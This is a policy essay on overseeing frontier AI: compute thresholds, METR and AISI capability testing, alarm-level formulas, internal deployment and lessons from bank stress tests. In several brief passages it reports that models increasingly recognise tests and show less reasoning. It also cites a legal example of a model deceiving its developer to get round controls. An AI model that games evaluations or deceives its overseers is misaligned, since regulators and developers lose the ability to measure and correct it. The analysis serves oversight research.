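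Resilience also demands a lot of expertise. To decide which defences to build first, someone has to know what the next models will be able to do. Biologists have to keep the list of dangerous DNA sequences up to date. Narayanan and Kapoor list greater technical expertise in government as a prerequisite. Congress would have to fund the work and agencies would have to cooperate, and the later essay admits that the US government isn't known for being good at this. The plan would give the state less power over AI companies, but anyone who doubts the state's competence has almost as much reason to doubt that it could carry out the plan.

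### Fear of state power

The second group's argument works even if officials are highly competent:

1. Overseeing frontier models requires the power to inspect, delay or copy them.
2. Officials could use that power to favour friendly companies, punish critics or watch citizens.
3. Outsiders would struggle to notice or stop them.
4. The harm from such abuse would be greater than the harm that oversight prevented.
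5. So governments should not have the power.

The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, explains how officials might abuse the power to delay new models. If a model needs only the government's approval before it can earn revenue, an administration can demand concessions in return. A company losing $500 million a month to the delay might agree to change how its chatbot discusses the president, and neither side would need to put the agreement in writing.

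In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Patel (2026) worries about who will command the models. Patel expects AIs to do nearly all military, government and private work within 20 years. Human subordinates sometimes refuse orders, as East German border guards did when they declined to shoot in 1989. But a government with its own copy of a model's weights could remove the model's refusals, as the Apertus team did for testing. Patel also fears that officials could stretch vague terms in safety laws, for instance by calling a model manipulative because it criticises tariffs. Patel would rather regulate specific destructive uses than the technology itself.

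Similar fears appear across American politics. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, warned that Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own half of the major AI companies could lead to Chinese-style surveillance (ANI, *David Sacks Warns Govt AI Control Risks 'CCP-Style' System*, 2026). Noble and McSherry, writing from a civil-liberties perspective in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (2026), call the Trump administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst.

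The first premise treats the powers to examine, copy and delay a model as one, but a law can grant them separately. Testers who use a model through the company's interface never hold a copy, and AISI can examine a model without being able to delay it. Someone who mainly fears surveillance should object most to copying, so this argument is a serious one against a publicly owned frontier model. The power to delay should matter most to someone worried about favouritism. Both have a much weaker case against a testing body that can only examine models and publish its findings.

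The second premise is easy to believe, since the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The third is true of the current American system. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework for reviewing models. The government still hadn't published the framework in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Kristian Stout, in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), warns that a voluntary review with classified standards could "grow teeth later". But much of this secrecy is a choice, since a government can publish its criteria and reasons while keeping the details of a weapons test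 classified.

Nobody has established the fourth premise, and doing so would be hard because it compares two harms that are difficult to estimate. Zhang's objection also applies in reverse, because a powerful model that the government can't inspect still has an owner, who may use it against rivals or the public. The right comparison is therefore between a flawed government and flawed companies.

### Whether weak testers make a weak state

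The Fable episode suggests that keeping the testing body small is a poor safeguard against state power. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from the model, and Anthropic, which couldn't check every user's nationality, shut it down for everyone. Londoño writes that officials relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an evaluation by experts. CAISI's small size did nothing to restrain the White House, whose power came from trade law.

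In *What Should Be Done*, Ball (2026) argued that the administration didn't seem to know what would make such a model safe enough to release. Ball had an interest in the matter, being about to join OpenAI, whose own model was restricted. But the way the shutdown ended supports the point. Fable returned after the Commerce Department's AI laboratory tested its new safety filter, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The testers gave the government a technical reason to lift the ban. Without them, politicians would have had the same powers but fewer people to tell them that a fear was exaggerated.

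The best reply is that experts can also make a bad decision look respectable. They work for the same president, who could publicise the findings that suit him and withhold the rest. The Fable ban was clumsy, drew heavy criticism and ended within weeks. A routine delay with a technical report attached might draw much less attention, and companies might stop objecting to it.

This is a reason to limit what officials can do with a test result, and Londoño proposes something similar. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), Londoño warns that the power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. Londoño dislikes drug-style approval but considers the informal system worse in some ways, because a company can't find out the standard or appeal a decision. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks, sets clear criteria and subjects regulators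 to oversight. Under such a law, an official who blocked a model might have to defend the decision in court, and would need expert testers to do it.

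## Whether a regulator can tell in time that a model is near a threshold

All four camps rely on someone noticing a dangerous model early enough to act, whether that person works for a government, a licensed checker, an insurer or the company itself. The main things to watch are the computing that goes into a model, its test scores, the trend in scores from one model to the next, and what companies report about incidents and about the models they use in-house. An official can learn about the computing before training starts, but test scores require a model to test, and an incident report comes after something has gone wrong.

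### What training compute still reveals

The rule of thumb for compute counts six operations per weight for each word of training text. Predicting the word takes about two of them, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes the other four. Leading models used around 15 trillion words in early 2025, according to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on that much text, takes

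6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

A model trained with more than 10^25 but fewer than 10^26 floating-point operations is above the EU's threshold and below the one that California and New York use. The European Commission would presume that the model poses a systemic risk, while neither state would count it as a frontier model, although its abilities are the same in all three places.

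Compute used to be a better guide to how large an advance to expect. Caputo explains that a model's prediction error fell regularly as companies added computing and text, so officials could roughly estimate the size of the next advance. They could also find the companies attempting one by tracking purchases of chips and electricity. By early 2025, however, much of the companies' progress was coming from "reasoning" models, which do more calculation on each problem after training. The EU threshold counts only the computing used for training, and Caputo thought it would take a very broad reading of its wording to include computing used later.

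The effect is large in hacking tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes simulated attacks in which a model can read and write up to 100 million tokens (words and pieces of words) per attempt. AISI thinks performance would probably keep improving above that limit, and that recent models gain the most from a higher one. A model's danger therefore depends partly on how much its user is willing to spend on tokens, which nobody knows when training ends.

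The computing needed to train a model to a given ability also falls each year, by a factor of between 3 and 60 according to estimates cited in Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). At the slow end of that range, an ability that takes 10^26 operations this year would take about 3 × 10^25 next year. At the fast end it would take under 2 × 10^24, roughly a quarter of what the Swiss team used for the larger Apertus model. Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but with estimates this far apart they would be guessing by how much. Barnett adds that developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites, which would make it harder to find. These are weaknesses in Barnett's own plan, which would use compute thresholds to let governments halt AI development.

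Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, suggest treating compute as "a floor, not a ceiling". A model above the threshold deserves a closer look, but officials can't assume that one below it is harmless. That seems right. An overseer can still use compute to decide which companies to call, months before there is a model to test.

### How testers measure a dangerous ability

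The non-profit METR tests models on software, machine-learning and security tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. Staff first set up access to the model and watch how it behaves. They then get the best performance they can from it on a small practice set of tasks, choosing a scaffold and fixing failures that have little to do with ability, such as misunderstanding how to use a tool. After that, they run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, for about 1,000 runs in total.

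A careful evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so a 30-day government review has time for one and perhaps a repeat. The runs take a day in theory, but equipment breaks, some tasks turn out to be faulty, and staff have to search for runs in which the model cheated. Several people review the suspicious runs before anyone calculates a result.

METR reports the result as a time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they take a skilled person. If h is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, a simple version of the curve that METR fits gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

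p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at four hours and b at 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its time horizon is therefore one hour if a regulator cares about 80% reliability and 16 hours if 20% is enough. For an attacker who can try again after a failure, 20% may well be enough.

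The curve is also an average over very different tasks. METR reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model well below a threshold on average may still be able to do the one task that matters to someone planning an attack.

Horizon estimates become least precise when an overseer needs them most. Understanding AI reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its ability ended. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A published horizon can be too high as well as too low, partly because it depends on METR's own choices. METR (2026) found that leaving out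 publicly available tasks would cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%. Correcting for errors in the estimates of how long people take on the tasks might cut the figures for the best models by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a cut of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

### How elicitation and access change the result

AISI's main set of hacking tests allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, which the institute says understates what models can do. It keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit is sensible for following a trend, but an overseer also needs the best score that anybody can get from a model, to compare with a dangerous threshold.

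A model can also change while it is being evaluated. AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then received a newer one. The newer version completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. An overseer that tested each named model only once would have missed this. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and show less of their reasoning, so low scores and harmless-looking transcripts are weaker evidence than they used to be.

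Better access removes some of these errors, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With "black-box" access, testers can only send requests and read the answers. "White-box" access gives them the weights and the calculations inside the network, so they can retrain the model to bring out a hidden ability or search much more efficiently for inputs that defeat its safeguards. "Outside-the-box" access covers the company's documents, training data and internal test results, which testers can use to find out whether the company looked properly for a danger.

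For some government tests, companies have since compromised by keeping the weights but letting testers use a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, so that nobody mistakes a refusal for an inability. This provides much of what a hacking test needs, with little risk that someone will steal the weights. But testers still can't retrain the model unless the company offers to do it for them, and a determined thief would get the most out of a stolen copy by retraining it.

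Testers have full access to models with public weights but don't always use it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI got round the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. It did no model-specific elicitation, and says this probably makes its results slightly too low.

### Setting the alarm early enough

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards once a model can carry out hacking tasks that take a human expert 40 hours. The overseer tests the leading models every two months, officials need two months to reach a decision, and the company needs four months to install the safeguards. If a model passes the alarm level, the point at which officials start to act, just after a test, the safeguards will be in place eight months later. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it will quadruple in that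 time. The alarm level therefore has to be set at ten-hour tasks.

The testers' scores will be too low if their elicitation is imperfect. If a model's real horizon is 1.5 times what they measure, a model that can do ten-hour tasks will score about 6.7 hours, so that is where the alarm has to be. With a doubling time of d months, a total delay of L months and an under-elicitation factor of e,

alarm = threshold ÷ (2^(L/d) × e).

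The example is illustrative. No law sets a 40-hour threshold, and nobody can know e in advance, because testers who knew what they were missing would go and get it. Researchers have measured the doubling time, however. METR (2026) put it at 131 days, or 4.3 months, for software tasks since 2023. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which tested hacking with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The table shows where each estimate would put the alarm with the rest of the example unchanged.

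| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Alarm for a 40-hour threshold (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking tasks, as of November 2025 | 8 | 13.3 |
| Lyptus Research, hacking tasks since 2024 | 5.7 | 10.1 |
| AISI, hacking tasks since late 2024, as of February 2026 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| METR, software tasks since 2023 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| Illustrative example | 4 | 6.7 |

The estimates use different tasks and levels of reliability, and all predate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. Leaving out any single model moves AISI's figure of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0, but the longest horizons in its data come from just six tasks.

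An alarm based on an outdated doubling time can come too late. An overseer who trusted the estimate from November 2025 would have set the alarm at 13.3 hours, which corresponds to a real horizon of 20 hours. If ability was actually doubling every 4.7 months, models would have reached 40 hours more than three months before the safeguards were ready.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but new models come out every few months, and a single release that quadrupled the horizon would take models straight from the alarm level to the threshold. The measurement may also be too rough to use. The range for Opus 4.6, from 5 hours to 66, includes both the alarm at 6.7 hours and the threshold at 40. METR measures software work rather than hacking, but an official given a range that wide couldn't tell whether the model was still safe, near the threshold or already past it.

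Setting the alarm lower helps with both problems but produces more false alarms. In the example it goes off at a quarter of the ability that the law treats as dangerous, and progress might stall before reaching that level. The fourth camp would reasonably object to halting a model when the alarm goes off. It makes more sense for an early alarm to trigger light preparations, such as more frequent tests and work on safeguards, and to save burdensome measures for the threshold itself.

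Shortening the delay is probably the better option. Cutting it from eight months to four would raise the alarm level from 6.7 hours to 13.3, the same effect as halving the speed of AI progress. An overseer can't control that speed, but it can shorten the delay by testing models during training and agreeing with ministers in advance on what will happen when the alarm goes off.

### The jump in hacking ability in 2026

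In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded both of AISI's trend lines, the slower one from November and the faster one from February. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the institute's main set of tests, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with the limit on tokens. AISI could therefore tell that there had been a jump but not how big it was. In May, it still didn't know whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

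Many people had predicted the general direction. IFP writes that the US government had more than a year of warnings that AI was approaching this point and was still largely unprepared. In the days after the release, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Some federal agencies had access to Mythos and others didn't. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still lacked access weeks later. IFP is arguing for a bigger CAISI, so it has a reason to emphasise how badly things went, but the cybersecurity agency's lack of access is hard to reconcile with a government that was prepared.

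Britain was better placed, because AISI had tested Mythos Preview before its release. The institute published its results in April, and two ministers wrote an open letter to warn businesses. AISI's staff recognised the jump as soon as they had the model, which is roughly what a good testing body can offer. But they hadn't foreseen its size, and businesses still had to repair their software after the warning.

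AISI then built harder tests. The hardest, "Zero Energy", is a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke in on every run they completed. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

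If work on Zero Energy began straight after the April results, the test can't have been ready before September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A test that takes five months to build has to be designed for models that don't exist yet. Results on this test also went from no successes to complete success from one model to the next, so it would have given no warning even if AISI had had it in the spring.

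A test with tasks of graded difficulty gives better warning. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports an evaluation on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, while the newer GPT-6 Astra solved 63% and 39%. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, "elite". Someone who saw only the older model's scores would have known that the ability was emerging. The elite category can still be used to measure improvement in the next model.

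OpenAI's rules define a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached that level. It isolated its testing, tightened the protection of the weights, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

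The company made its decision and put its safeguards in place in less than a month. It could do this because it had written its rules in 2023 and already had safeguards for less capable models. A regulator starting from nothing would have struggled to reach a decision in that time, let alone see it carried out.

Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, OpenAI acted because it couldn't show that its model was below the threshold. This rule is useful to an overseer with noisy measurements, since a range from 5 to 66 hours is enough to trigger it. Companies will sometimes have to protect models that turn out to be harmless, but they can make this less common by running better tests, which gives them a reason to pay for some.

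AISI's results supported OpenAI's view that GPT-6.2 Astra was in the Critical category. The institute tested the model from 10 to 13 November, before its release, but did not publish the results until 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. At the same time, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) to tell organisations that the risks they faced had changed. Most of them first heard of the danger when the model was already on sale, though with its safeguards on.

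A further deadline comes when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because safeguards no longer hold after that. AISI estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A hospital group that needs eight months to replace its old software therefore can't wait until a closed model crosses the threshold to start.

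The gap may be wider after a sudden jump. AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that British and American testers jointly examined Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, and found it better than earlier open models but well behind the leading American ones. Kimi K3 also helped develop attacks without refusing. The lag gives defenders some time, but the amount is uncertain.

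### Models that never leave the company

Every test described so far concerned a model that a company had released or was preparing to release. But a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why internal use may be more dangerous than public use. Employees often work with versions trained to comply with any request. These versions may be able to read and change the company's private code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Staff can also adjust such a model continuously, so there is no launch date to prompt an inspection.

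Outsiders get very little information about a model used only inside a company. If it misbehaves, there are no user complaints, press reports or tests by rivals to reveal the problem, as there would be with a public model, and officials can't ask about a model they don't know exists. Internal models also affect the models that follow. Kwon and Casper quote the head of Anthropic as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". If AI speeds up the building of AI, the doubling time in the alarm formula will shrink first inside companies, where overseers can't see it.

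Two American states have started to deal with this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk as, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's governor signed the final text in March 2026, and the law created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The European rules treat internal use differently.

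| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| Reports on internal use | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Summary every three months, in the version that Kwon and Casper compared | Detailed report only when the model goes on the market |
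| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, stating whether internal use was involved | Serious incidents at any stage of the model's life |
| Outside check on the reports | None required | None required | The AI Office can evaluate the model |

The California deadlines come from Brookings, and the duty to report on internal use comes from the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. According to another analysis by the Legislature, legislators dropped an earlier draft's requirement that companies publish their assessments of internal models, made the summaries confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law applies these duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. New York also weakened its bill. The final version left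 out third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

There is good reason to keep the summaries confidential, since a public list of what an unreleased model can do would interest thieves. But confidentiality leaves a single state office to judge them. In California this is the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. It gets the company's summary of its own assessment but not the test data. Kwon and Casper add that both laws leave important terms such as "extensively" undefined, which gives companies a lot of room to decide which internal uses count.

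The reports are also slow compared with the technology. If ability doubles every four months, it grows by nearly 70% between quarterly summaries. A company could finish a model, use it for most of its research and replace it with a better one before officials read about the first.

Incident reports arrive faster, and they may be more useful than their name implies because SB 53 counts some cases in which nobody has been hurt. One example is a model that deceives its own developer to get round the controls on it, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An official who received three such reports from different companies in a month would see a pattern that no single company knew about. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents with the companies' names removed. However, the system depends on companies noticing the deception and judging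 it serious enough to report.

Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plant and can see its monitoring data as it comes in. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the resident evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft. They could have watched events at OpenAI in early August, when the company paused some of its internal work on a model that the public couldn't yet use. Instead, the government and everyone else depended on OpenAI to run the tests, interpret them correctly and tell the truth about them. OpenAI seems to have done so this time, but no law required it to pause the work.

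### Abilities without an agreed threshold

A danger threshold is easier to define for hacking in one respect, because people broadly agree on what a dangerous model would be able to do. Other abilities, such as forecasting, have improved sharply without any such agreement. AI systems were far behind the best human forecasters in 2025 and had roughly caught up by late 2026. Good forecasts help a ministry plan for a drought, but they could also help a hostile army choose when to attack. It is hard to say how accurate forecasts would have to be for the potential harm to outweigh the benefit.

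Persuasion raises similar problems. AISI took part in a large study, published in *Science*, in which chatbots tried to change people's minds about politics. Training a model to persuade and giving it better instructions increased its persuasiveness more than making it bigger did. A compute threshold would therefore be a poor way to find the most persuasive models.

The people who write the rules disagree about whether to track persuasion. In 2025, OpenAI removed it from the list of dangers in its safety framework. That same year, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list, and the EU's code of practice also included it. A testing body can measure how persuasive each new model is, but until someone sets a threshold, no company or regulator has to act on the results.

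## What happened when regulators built their own prediction models

Regulators in banking, insurance and nuclear power have checked private prediction models for decades, and some eventually built or paid for their own. In these industries the company and the regulator estimate the same quantity, such as a bank's losses in a recession, so outsiders can see where the two disagree and sometimes which was right. Banking has the fullest record because its regulators first tried relying on the banks' own models.

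### Why regulators let banks use their own models

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the first international agreement on capital, from 1988, a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, whether that company was a profitable supermarket chain or a struggling restaurant. The rule was easy to check, but it encouraged banks to prefer lending to the restaurant, which paid more interest, since both loans required the same amount of capital.

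The second agreement, Basel II, appeared in 2004 and let banks base the calculation on their own estimates of default. Banks have years of records on their borrowers, and they need good estimates anyway to decide whom to lend to and at what price. Regulators therefore expected the banks' estimates to be better than any a regulator could produce. A supervisor still had to approve each model before the bank could use it.

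A small change in a bank's estimate of default risk can save it a lot of capital. For example, a bank might have a €1 million company loan with two and a half years to run, on which it would lose 45% if the borrower defaulted. Under the Basel II formula, it needs about €74,000 of capital if it estimates the chance of default within a year at 1%. Halving that estimate to 0.5% cuts the capital by about a quarter, to about €56,000. A supervisor who suspects that 0.5% is too low can't prove it from one loan, or even from a few hundred in a good year.

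### How the banks' estimates turned out

German banks moved to the model-based approach one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, a bank could have some loans under its own model and others under the old fixed rules. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) used this gradual change to compare the two kinds of loan. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' models had predicted. In a portfolio of 10,000 loans with a predicted default rate of 1%, that would mean 150 to 200 defaults instead of 100. Loans made under the model-based approach also defaulted more often than the others, although they required less capital.

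The banks charged more interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about risks missing from the figures they gave their supervisors. In a later version of the study, Behn and colleagues found more underreporting at banks that had more to gain from it, a pattern that honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a way to detect bias without waiting for defaults. Large American companies often borrow from a syndicate, a group of banks that share one loan. Each bank estimates the chance that the same borrower will default, so their estimates ought to be similar, but banks with less capital reported lower risk. The difference could reach a percentage point across a portfolio, enough to raise a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third.

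A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. To raise the ratio by a third without adding capital, a bank has to reduce its risk-weighted assets by a quarter. Slides for *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* give a slightly smaller maximum reduction, 20%. Plosser and Santos (2018) report in the published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, that the pattern remained after they allowed for lasting differences between banks, so it isn't just that some banks are always more optimistic. The pattern was strongest for large, risky loans that outsiders would find hard to assess.

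Banks seem to do the same with trading risk. A bank typically reports a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. These estimates were least reliable when supervisors most needed them. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2016), in *Strategic under reporting of bank risk*, found that after a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded the reported level substantially more often in the following quarter. The effect was especially large when the whole financial system was under strain.

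These researchers compared the banks' estimates with actual results or with each other, so they didn't have to build a rival model of the banks' loans. But counting defaults takes years, and comparing banks shows only which ones are more optimistic than the rest. If every bank in a syndicate had assumed that house prices could never fall across the whole country, their estimates would have agreed and the comparison would have shown nothing wrong.

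### The Federal Reserve's own stress test

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Congress told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to test every year whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession. The Fed writes a scenario in which, for example, unemployment soars and house prices collapse. It collects detailed data on each bank's loans and trading positions, in up to 17 filings a year, and runs the data through 21 linked models of its own. Some models estimate loan losses, trading losses or revenue, and the last ones combine the results into a capital ratio for each of the next nine quarters. The Fed assumes each bank stays the same size throughout, so a bank can't pass by supposing it would stop lending in a recession.

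Since 2020 the result has determined a "stress capital buffer", which the bank must hold on top of the basic minimum. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the formula, which amounts to

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + (one year's planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets).

If the answer is below 2.5%, the buffer is 2.5%. The table works through the calculation for an invented bank, ignoring taxes.

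| Item | $ billion | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets | 500 | 100% |
| Capital at the start | 60 | 12.0% |
| Losses on loans and trading in the scenario | −31 | −6.2% |
| Revenue after expenses in the scenario | +13 | +2.6% |
| Capital at the lowest point | 42 | 8.4% |
| One year's planned dividends | 3 | 0.6% |

The buffer is 12.0 − 8.4 + 0.6 = 4.2%, or $21 billion. With the basic minimum of 4.5%, the bank needs $43.5 billion to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. If the Fed revises its models and projects losses 10% higher, the bank needs another $3.1 billion, although nothing about the bank has changed.

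The Fed tries to keep its models independent of the banks' own projections, which removes much of the opportunity for the bias that Plosser and Santos found. Some bias can still enter, because the Fed uses banks' internal credit ratings to project losses on loans to companies without publicly traded shares. The tested banks' capital has risen by more than $1 trillion since 2009, and their capital ratios have more than doubled. The stress test probably caused some of the increase, but regulators raised other capital requirements in the same period, so it is hard to say how much.

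### The dispute over publishing the models

For years the Fed published only general descriptions of its models. In 2017 it explained that if it disclosed more, banks might rearrange their business to get better results without becoming any safer. They might all buy the assets that did well in the models, so that one shock would hurt all of them. They might also copy the Fed's models and stop looking for dangers that those models missed, a problem the Fed called "model monoculture".

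Suppose the Fed's model projects losses of 5% on every hotel loan in a recession, when actual losses would be 8% for resort hotels and 2% for airport hotels. A bank that knew the equation might sell its airport loans and buy resort loans, which pay more interest. The model would still project losses of 5%, but the bank's actual losses on that money would rise from 2% to 8%.

In December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents large banks, sued the Fed together with the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio business groups. The plaintiffs objected to the secrecy around the stress tests. They supported the tests and capital buffers, but argued that the Fed was in effect making law without publishing it or asking for comments. Banks could appeal their results, but the plaintiffs questioned how anyone could do so effectively without knowing the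 standard. Successful appeals were rare, though Goldman Sachs won one in 2024 that lowered its buffer from 6.4% to 6.2%.

The banks also complained that their capital requirements swung from year to year for no clear reason, so they held spare capital that they could have lent. The models were part of the problem. Losses from fraud, lawsuits, cyberattacks and similar events made up 22% of projected losses in 2024, yet the Fed didn't tell individual banks what it had projected for them. Changes in the scenarios also contributed. The interest rate on ten-year government bonds stayed the same in the 2018 scenario but fell by about 2.2 percentage points in the 2019 one, which greatly changed the projected value of the banks' bonds. Some of this variation is useful, because a bank that knew the test would always assume falling rates would have less reason to prepare for rising ones, which helped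 to bring down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

On gaming, the banks replied that if a bank could improve its score without reducing its risk, the model had a weakness, which outside experts could help fix if the Fed published the model. That is partly right, but the Fed has to find and fix every weakness, because a bank needs only one to game the model. Banks also have little reason to report a weakness that helps them. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who opposed disclosure, predicted a "one-way ratchet" in his October 2025 *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, in which banks object to whatever raises their capital requirements and keep quiet about whatever lowers them.

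By then the Fed had largely accepted the banks' demand. It had announced the day before the lawsuit that it would seek public comment on its models, and a judge paused the case in May 2025 at the request of both sides, according to Banking Dive. The Fed's October 2025 proposal included the models' equations, variables and coefficients. Under it, the Fed would publish full documentation every year and ask for comments on the scenarios and on any important change to the models.

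The Federal Reserve conceded that disclosure would make gaming easier and might leave the test out of date, but concluded that the benefits justified these drawbacks. It also proposed two precautions. The test would use each bank's balance sheet from 30 September instead of 31 December, so the Fed could publish the scenario after it was too late for banks to rearrange their loans. However, the figures would be three months older when the Fed used them. For trading positions, the Fed could pick any date in a whole year instead of a five-month period.

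Barr didn't think this was enough. The Fed had made no attempt to estimate how much gaming would reduce capital, and once it had published a model, it couldn't take it back. Barr also calculated that the proposed changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have made the banks look about $115 billion better capitalised in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a new revenue model to offset most of this. But that model would rely partly on the banking industry's own estimates of income and expenses, so Barr doubted that the offset would last. If he is right, the Fed will have reintroduced some of the bias that its own models were supposed to keep out.

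### A published model that went out of date

An earlier American stress test shows what can go wrong when a regulator publishes its model and then leaves it unchanged. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) used the test to set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013), in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, describe the model as fully disclosed and say that it "failed spectacularly". Both companies met the capital requirements until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008.

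*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, a later version of the study by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, identifies two main faults. OFHEO never updated the model's equations or parameters while the rule was in force, even though the mortgage market was changing quickly. Its house-price scenario was also too mild. Either fault would have made the model underestimate losses.

OFHEO's experience supports Barr's worry about stagnation, but it doesn't show that disclosure caused the failure. OFHEO could have published its model and still updated it every year. The case also weakens the banks' argument that public scrutiny improves a model, since anyone could have examined this one for years. Scrutiny only helps if someone with an interest in finding faults looks for them and the regulator acts on the findings.

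### Where the Fed's rule stands

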